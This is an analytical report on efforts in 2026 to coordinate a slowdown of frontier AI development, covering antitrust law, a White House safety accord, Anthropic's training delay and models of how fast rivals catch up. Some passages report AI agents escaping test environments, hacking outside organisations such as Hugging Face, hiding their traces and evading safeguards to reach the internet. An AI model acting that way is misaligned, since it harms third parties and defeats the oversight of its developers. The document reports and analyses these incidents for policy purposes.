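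*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other leaders' public endorsements as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

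The endorsements alone look like a weak basis for a case, since nobody said how much anyone would slow down or for how long. The weeks of private talks could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. *Coordinated Pausing* advises developers to make independent commitments without discussing them with each other, and this lawsuit tests how safe that advice is. If a court accepts that public statements can amount to an agreement, companies will have to be careful even about announcing that they would pause if others did.

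The suit seeks an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Because state attorneys general can sue as well as private plaintiffs, the companies could face years in court even if the federal agencies left a pause alone.

### How strong is the barrier?

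Some lawyers think companies are exaggerating the problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead also thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. He thinks the main harm comes from uncertainty, which makes companies avoid even lawful cooperation. Whether companies may agree to stop development is a harder legal question, and we can infer little about it from the legality of joint testing.

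The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several believed existing law was already enough to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. One disagreed, saying that the engineers' case arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

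A company could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before joining an agreement. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions and does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead suspects that developers have been reluctant to ask because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off than before.

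Congress has relaxed antitrust law for cooperation in other fields. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it would probably protect joint testing and not a pause. A 2015 law allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. That exemption would make it safer for developers to warn rivals about a failed test, but it is far less clear that it would cover an agreement to stop work afterwards.

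The Defense Production Act might go further. Section 708 lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for the national defence, and it can protect companies from antitrust claims when they follow those agreements. This would need no new law, but the President would have to believe that pausing AI strengthens national defence, and the Trump administration has instead urged American developers to outpace China.

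### The 2026 inquiry and the European position

Federal guidelines issued in 2000 explained which kinds of cooperation between competitors the antitrust agencies would accept. They presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. This presumption would have done little to protect a pause, which works only if no such efforts continue. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

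On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The questions in their announcement mentioned algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour, but not safety. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the agencies extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May. Several responses asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation among AI developers. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, and the experts who answered the chamber in November were still asking for guidance.

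Officials have shown more interest in clarifying the law than in relaxing it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained in February that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". In September he said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior American official was more open that month, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

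By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and *Coordinated Pausing* warns that even discussing plans to pause could violate it. The treaty allows some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but not if they let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pause by every leading developer would have trouble meeting that condition. The EU's top antitrust enforcer also regards competition as a way to reduce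 the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the formal models of a race, however, more competitors usually lead to less care.

Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a pause that companies arrange and enforce among themselves, but hardly affects one that a government orders. This supports the sceptics' view of private agreements, though legislators could remove the obstacle by changing the law. Companies may also use the law as an excuse. A chief executive who believes that racing could kill everyone has reason to risk a lawsuit, and Altman has said publicly that OpenAI need not wait for permission to begin.

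### Why keep antitrust suspicion at all?

Industries have often presented agreements that benefit them as safety measures. The engineers who said low bids would endanger the public also stood to earn more from higher bids. One of the chamber's experts warned of a "long history" of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption a "ruse".

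An antitrust exemption could do harm even if the companies were sincere about safety. Developers who agreed to improve their models more slowly could cut their spending while charging the same for subscriptions, and they could gradually come to keep the agreement for the profit. If they could also punish companies that stayed out, perhaps by denying them chips, they would control who could compete. *Coordinated Pausing* advises against this kind of retaliation, partly for legal reasons. That advice protects newcomers, but it also leaves the agreement with no way to respond to a capable developer that refuses to join.

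Felstead wants more safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption. He proposes amending the research act to cover a pause only if developers can show that it reduces a specific risk and agree on it through a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. A pause after a failed test could meet those conditions if it had an end date, but a pause "until alignment is solved" could not because it has no time limit.

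## The White House accord of September 2026

Government backing would remove most of the antitrust risk from an agreement to slow down, and the leading AI developers had a chance to ask for it in September 2026. On 12 September, the leaders of four developers publicly supported slower progress. Seventeen days later, their companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers audits but does not limit the speed of AI development.

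### Anthropic's conditions and a summer of incidents

In June the Anthropic Institute, the company's group for studying AI's effects on society, published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. It listed the conditions under which Anthropic would support a pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped on the same terms. A company in a stag hunt would set conditions much like these, because it wants to pause only if the others do. The conditions also don't require Anthropic to give anything up until other developers meet them.

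The companies' worries became more concrete that summer, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment. The agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and Amodei writes that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task. He describes agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, adds that the agents hid the traces of their actions. The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt.

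According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In the formal models, willingness to pause depends on how dangerous a company's leaders think racing is, so a scare shared by several companies could make them more willing to pause.

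In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world may need the option to buy time and currently has no way to do so. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders, among them Amodei.

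John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. Players in a stag hunt can fail to cooperate for lack of it. A chief scientist who sees a rival's chief scientist on the same list has a little more reason to expect cooperation, although neither can commit a company by signing. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

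### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's September essay turned the employees' request for tools into a plan. In January, according to Puel, he had still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He now proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits a team from an outside body such as METR. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the alignment of the training process as well as of finished models.
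2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government help with some of this, partly because of antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Puel describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised to act unilaterally, but Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause. He is right that the new measures were modest, since a company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time but can keep working at full speed. Only the later steps limit progress, and Anthropic could not take those alone.

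Three rival leaders replied within nine hours, and Berkowitz quotes each reply. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the public letter of 2023. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

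Altman offered the most of the three, since a private company faces less pressure from shareholders to grow. But none of the three gave a figure for how much they would slow down, and agreeing with an essay, like signing an open letter, is not binding.

That night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He had a point about the first step, which any company can take alone. A company can also delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November.

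The challenge is a less fair test of whether the companies were sincere, because a company in a stag hunt sincerely wants to slow down but will not do so alone. Sacks was also among those arguing that weekend that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he believed that, he was daring the companies to do something he thought would harm the country.

### What the six companies signed

Trump had already ruled out a slowdown when the executives met him at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said that morning he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the company leaders had drafted a list of principles. The resulting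 document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one page of signatures.

Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. All five of the largest American developers therefore joined, unlike with the 2023 letter. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign company. Nvidia could punish a developer by refusing to sell to it, but the accord gives Nvidia no such role, and Nvidia would lose sales if its customers slowed down.

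webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In a pause agreement, each company would owe something to the others, and a breach by one would release the rest or let them respond. The signatories of this accord made parallel promises about their own conduct, so none of them gained a right to complain about another.

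The main part of the accord consists of four layers of controls and audits, which every company is supposed to set up.

**Internal controls.** Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The named risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also prevent their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, a response to the summer's incidents. The named risks do not include AI that speeds up AI research, although this was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down. A company could therefore comply with this clause while its models built their successors faster and faster.

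**An internal team.** Companies must empower a team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings well before the summer's attacks (noted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On that account, the people who saw the danger could not make their superiors act. The accord asks companies to "empower" the team but does not give it the authority to stop anything.

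Companies must work with an **independent auditor or evaluator**, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This resembles Amodei's first step but requires much less. His evaluators would be inside the company all the time and would examine how it trains its models. The accord does not specify how often audits take place or what the auditor may see. The standard is also weak because the company decides what it intends its controls to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that poor controls were operating as intended.

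An independent committee of each company's board receives the audit reports and makes sure the company deals with any problems. The accord does not require the committee to pass the reports on to the government or the other signatories. So even a very good auditor would do little to reassure rivals, though reassuring them is the main purpose of verification in an agreement to slow down.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices "as model capabilities advance". This covers the common standards in Amodei's second step but not the limits on progress. Regular meetings could still be useful later, because companies that meet repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other, and they would have somewhere to negotiate a limit if they came to want one.

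According to the other clause, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, where the steps are the controls and audits. A law that copied the accord word for word would make the audits compulsory but still let companies train whatever they liked.

### The accord compared with a pause

An agreement to pause needs at least five things, and the accord has a distant relative of most of them.

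| What a pause needs | Closest thing in the accord | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on progress | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Any cap on capability, compute or speed |
| A trigger | A duty to fix the problems that controls or audits reveal | A finding that would stop training or release |
| A judge | An auditor and a board committee at each company | One body that applies the same test to everyone |
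| A penalty | Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" | A fine, or the loss of chips or contracts |
| A way to end | Regular meetings to update standards | A condition for resuming, since nothing stops |

The accord is weaker in one respect than these developers' Seoul commitments of 2024, which had loose thresholds but included a promise to stop. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had committed to them before.

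Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" and that their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. The text provides for mutual policing only through the regular meetings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead the public, which in principle might include a signatory that skipped its audits. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

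Private lawsuits may worry the companies more. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The risk of damages gives companies a reason to take more care, and perhaps more time. But it is a weak penalty for breaking a pause, because a company that breaks one without causing an accident has harmed nobody who could sue.

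### What Congress was considering

Senators had been working on stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The blocking power would have provided someone to judge whether a model was safe and a way to enforce that judgment. But if it applied only to a model's release, a company could still use the model internally for AI research, the use that most worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

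In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But by the morning of the White House meeting, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

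A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. He promised to keep pushing it, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* on 1 October. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban was the only one of these measures that would have stopped anyone from building more capable models. Berkowitz presented it as the extreme outcome that the companies might avoid by restraining themselves.

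The accord may have made legislation less likely. Duball calls it a stopgap for a federal law that Trump continues to oppose. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete, and that consensus was elusive. A politician who did not want to vote on a bill could now point to the accord the companies had already signed. But the Senate talks had stalled before the signing, so the accord cannot have caused that.

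### What followed

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice president, JD Vance, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would also be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Officials of that rank could put pressure on a company. But the accord sets no limit for them to enforce, and Trump had just promised not to impose one.

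Common rules were slower to appear. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the recent public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, and in early November still found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". Five weeks is a short time for competitors to write shared standards, especially with a lawsuit accusing four of them of colluding to slow down, but these companies had all called their proposals urgent.

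METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report gives some idea of how outside access works in practice. METR could use the unredacted figures to check how close the company was to its own threshold, but the redactions limited what it could tell anyone else. The everyday access that Amodei promised would go further than reviewing a report, because an evaluator could see whether the report matches what people inside the company are doing.

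An embedded evaluator would face the same secrecy problem. If it told Anthropic's rivals only whether the company was complying, they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence.

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Altman told CNBC the next day that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He also said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. On the same day, Basu reports, the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

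These facts are compatible, because pacing allows new products and new money. They also show how hard it is to test a company's claim to be pacing. Outsiders can see a company halt a rollout, which probably costs it something, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what models it would have trained if it weren't pacing. The data that OpenAI and Anthropic now share on how fast their models improve are a better basis for an agreement than statements on television.

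### "A start" or "self-policing"?

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only a start, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord did not slow anyone down, and Sacks had said seventeen days earlier that a failure to slow down would show that the companies' calls for pacing were a ploy.

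Some people think self-policing is the right approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents.

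The best argument for calling the accord a start is that verification has to come before limits. Companies cannot sensibly agree on a speed until they can measure it and check each other, and independent auditors with experience of frontier models could help with that. The regular meetings could also lead to progress. But auditors who report only to the board of the company that hired them do not yet verify anything for anyone outside it. Until the companies share results or accept a common auditor, Trump's description fits the text better than Amodei's.

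The episode supports the sceptics' claim that a pause agreement would not form, but less strongly than it first appears to. Four leaders had publicly favoured slowing down, their companies were represented in the same building, and the companies still signed nothing about speed. But they were guests of a president who opposed any restriction, and they had only two weeks to negotiate. Nobody yet knows what these companies would sign if a government that wanted a slowdown offered them legal protection and threatened penalties.

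Anthropic's June conditions also required developers in several countries to take part, and the outlook for that was worse. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. After the signing, Trump played down further cooperation, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) treated this as a rejection of cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

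An incident channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrain either country's developers. Without a Chinese commitment, Amodei's plan has to stop at its second step, and the American lead over China would limit how much the companies could slow down.

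## How long a leader can slow down before rivals catch up

A developer that slows down uses up its lead, and then a rival sets the pace of AI development. How long this takes depends on the size of the lead, how much the developer slows, and how fast its rivals move. Anthropic became a small test case in November 2026, when it slowed part of its work without waiting for other developers.

### What Anthropic put off

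On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

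This delay is much narrower than a pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other research continues, although the company is moving technical staff into work on safeguards. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That may reduce its sales, but it can still use those models itself.

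Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei calls it an experiment and wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had released a new model earlier that month and outsiders can't see its schedule. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could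 settle the question if they are free to publish the answer.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had traded for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Investors may have expected it to cost the company little.

### Six weeks that cost two or three days

Such investors would have been right if Lifland and the AI Futures Project are correct that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

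The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The model uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra processing power. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate how much effective compute a developer needs before AI could replace its programmers. They first based this on the length of the programming tasks AI could complete, and in August they added estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers. The model then simulates how better AI speeds up the research that improves it further. For Anthropic's delay, Lifland assumed that research continued in the meantime, so the postponed run can probably start with better algorithms.

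Waiting before using a new model has more effect because it slows the research itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates the effect on superintelligence (ASI), using the same group's latest forecasting model. The table gives its results for superintelligence and Lifland's for everything else.

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
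|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
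| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The waits cause so little delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), a critic of the 14-day promise, made a rougher estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of models remain before the point of no return and that progress stops completely during each wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He intended this estimate to be generous to Amodei, and it is more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found.

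These numbers are imprecise. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, but the group now thinks it is. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days, because the ranking depends mainly on whether research continues.

The estimate for the training delay also leaves out any effect on other people. A company that publicly gives up time shows its rivals that someone is willing to, and gives their staff an example to point to. Lifland sees a similar benefit in the 14-day wait, as practice for longer ones. But if all of Anthropic's rivals copied the training delay exactly, dangerous capabilities would still arrive only days later, so its value as an example depends on whether it leads to stronger measures. The model also excludes what Anthropic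 does with the time, and better protection against theft could be worth far more than three days.

### How OpenAI replied

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on the day of Amodei's announcement, proposing shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The two leading companies therefore both delayed some training that autumn, but started about two months apart. If they had agreed to delay together, their positions relative to each other would not have changed.

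OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more technical proposal about a week earlier. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that is lower for stronger models, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but identify several weaknesses. A company could game the measure. For instance, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. The limit also would not restrict later stages of training, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to automate AI research.

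If a rule stops a leading company from using better algorithms while its researchers keep finding them, the company builds up a stock of unused discoveries. Rivals could obtain these through leaks or theft and catch up quickly. If somebody broke the agreement, the company could also use them itself and get close to where it would have been without the slowdown. A slowed leader is therefore further ahead than it appears from its models, provided it can keep its discoveries secret.

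### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a leader is L months of normal-speed progress ahead of a follower. If the leader slows to a fraction s of normal speed and the follower moves at a fraction f, the gap shrinks by f − s each month, and the follower catches up after L/(f − s) months. For example, if a leader with a six-month lead halves its speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up in 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

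A follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows. If half the follower's speed comes from copying and the leader halves its own speed, the follower loses a quarter of its speed. That makes f 0.75, and the time it takes to catch up doubles to 24 months.

| Leader, six months ahead | Follower's speed | Months until it catches up | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 1 (no copying) | 12 | 6 months |
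| Half speed | 0.75 (half from copying) | 24 | 12 months |
| Full stop | 1 (no copying) | 6 | 6 months |
| Full stop | 0.5 (half from copying) | 12 | 12 months |

The last column shows how far behind its full-speed schedule the leader is when the follower catches up. This delay is the same whether the leader pauses or only slows down, because a pause adds delay faster but also uses up the lead faster. The two options differ in when the extra time comes and in whether researchers have newer models to study during it.

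Amodei hopes that pacing will provide "an extra year or two", but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not depend on copying, a lead of that size would provide 6 to 12 months. Pacing would provide a year or two only if about half of Chinese progress came from copying, or if something else slowed Chinese developers by as much.

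Even that is optimistic, because a follower six months behind still has six months of finished American work to copy and would not slow down straight away. A leader that uses up its whole lead also ends up level with its rival, which is when the formal models predict the strongest incentive to race. If it wants to stay two months ahead, it can use only four months of a six-month lead.

An American company that slows down alone has much less time before a rival catches up. If it is two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it can delay its work by at most two months before losing its lead, unless the rival slows down too. That is a good reason for Amodei's second step, in which companies in democratic countries slow down together. The training delay barely reduced Anthropic's lead, if Lifland's estimate is right.

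### How far ahead are American developers?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary enormously, partly because some count months and others compare test scores.

| Source | Month | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October | About 3%, "the lowest on record" |
| Artificial Analysis | October | 12 points (58 against 46), or about 21% |
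| Amodei | November | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November | Could reach nine months |

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure and puts the average gap over the previous year at 10% to 15%. The gap fell after Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for programming by AI agents. The October figure of 3% comes from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and the nine-month figure comes from Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

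The two figures for the same month, 3% and 21%, show that a percentage gap means little without knowing how hard the test was. On an easy test, most good models score close to the maximum, so the gap looks small. A harder test spreads them out. Neither percentage can go into the formula, which needs a lead measured in months. The sources also have a stake in how the gap is seen. China Daily is a state newspaper, and Amodei wants stricter limits on chip sales to China, which are easiest to justify if the lead is real but fragile.

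METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks roughly three times as long as its follower can.

All the scores compare models that outsiders can test. American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so their actual lead is probably longer than the public one. An agreement that kept the best models unreleased would make the lead even harder for outsiders to measure.

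The follower's speed, f in the formula, is the speed of whichever Chinese developer is fastest. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If the fastest Chinese developer stumbles, another can take its place, whereas a slowdown by the three American companies would slow most frontier development in the United States. But the Chinese developers also divide a limited supply of chips and researchers, which should make each of them slower.

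### Copying, chips and theft

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the form of copying that most worries American companies. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

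Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation supplies a quarter of a follower's speed, a follower that loses access to it would need eight months to close a six-month lead. If it supplies three quarters, the follower would need 24 months.

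American companies can also make copying harder without slowing down. If half of a follower's speed came from copying and the companies blocked all of it, the follower would move at half speed. A leader could then halve its own speed and never be caught. The companies can't realistically block all copying while they sell access to their models. But competitors can't easily distil a model that Anthropic holds back from general release, so holding models back may protect its lead as well as the public.

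Export controls on advanced chips also slow China. Ahmed lists them among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind, along with the crackdown on distillation and Chinese-made chips that are still maturing. But Chinese developers have partly made up for the missing chips by working more efficiently. Amodei wants to keep the controls even while America seeks China's cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz supports them too, though he admits he has not read them in full.

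The controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. A country whose rival is trying to hold it back may doubt that the rival wants a joint slowdown for safety reasons.

The formula would no longer apply if a rival stole the leading model's weights, because the theft would close the gap at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to take over the company's research, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights as well. If they are right, Anthropic's six weeks of security work could preserve more of its lead than the delay uses up. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, which is another reason chip controls matter.

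### When the leader is speeding up

The calculation so far assumes that the usual speed is constant, but METR found in November that Anthropic's speed has roughly doubled. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* compares how fast the company's models have recently improved on well-specified tasks with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work. They examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

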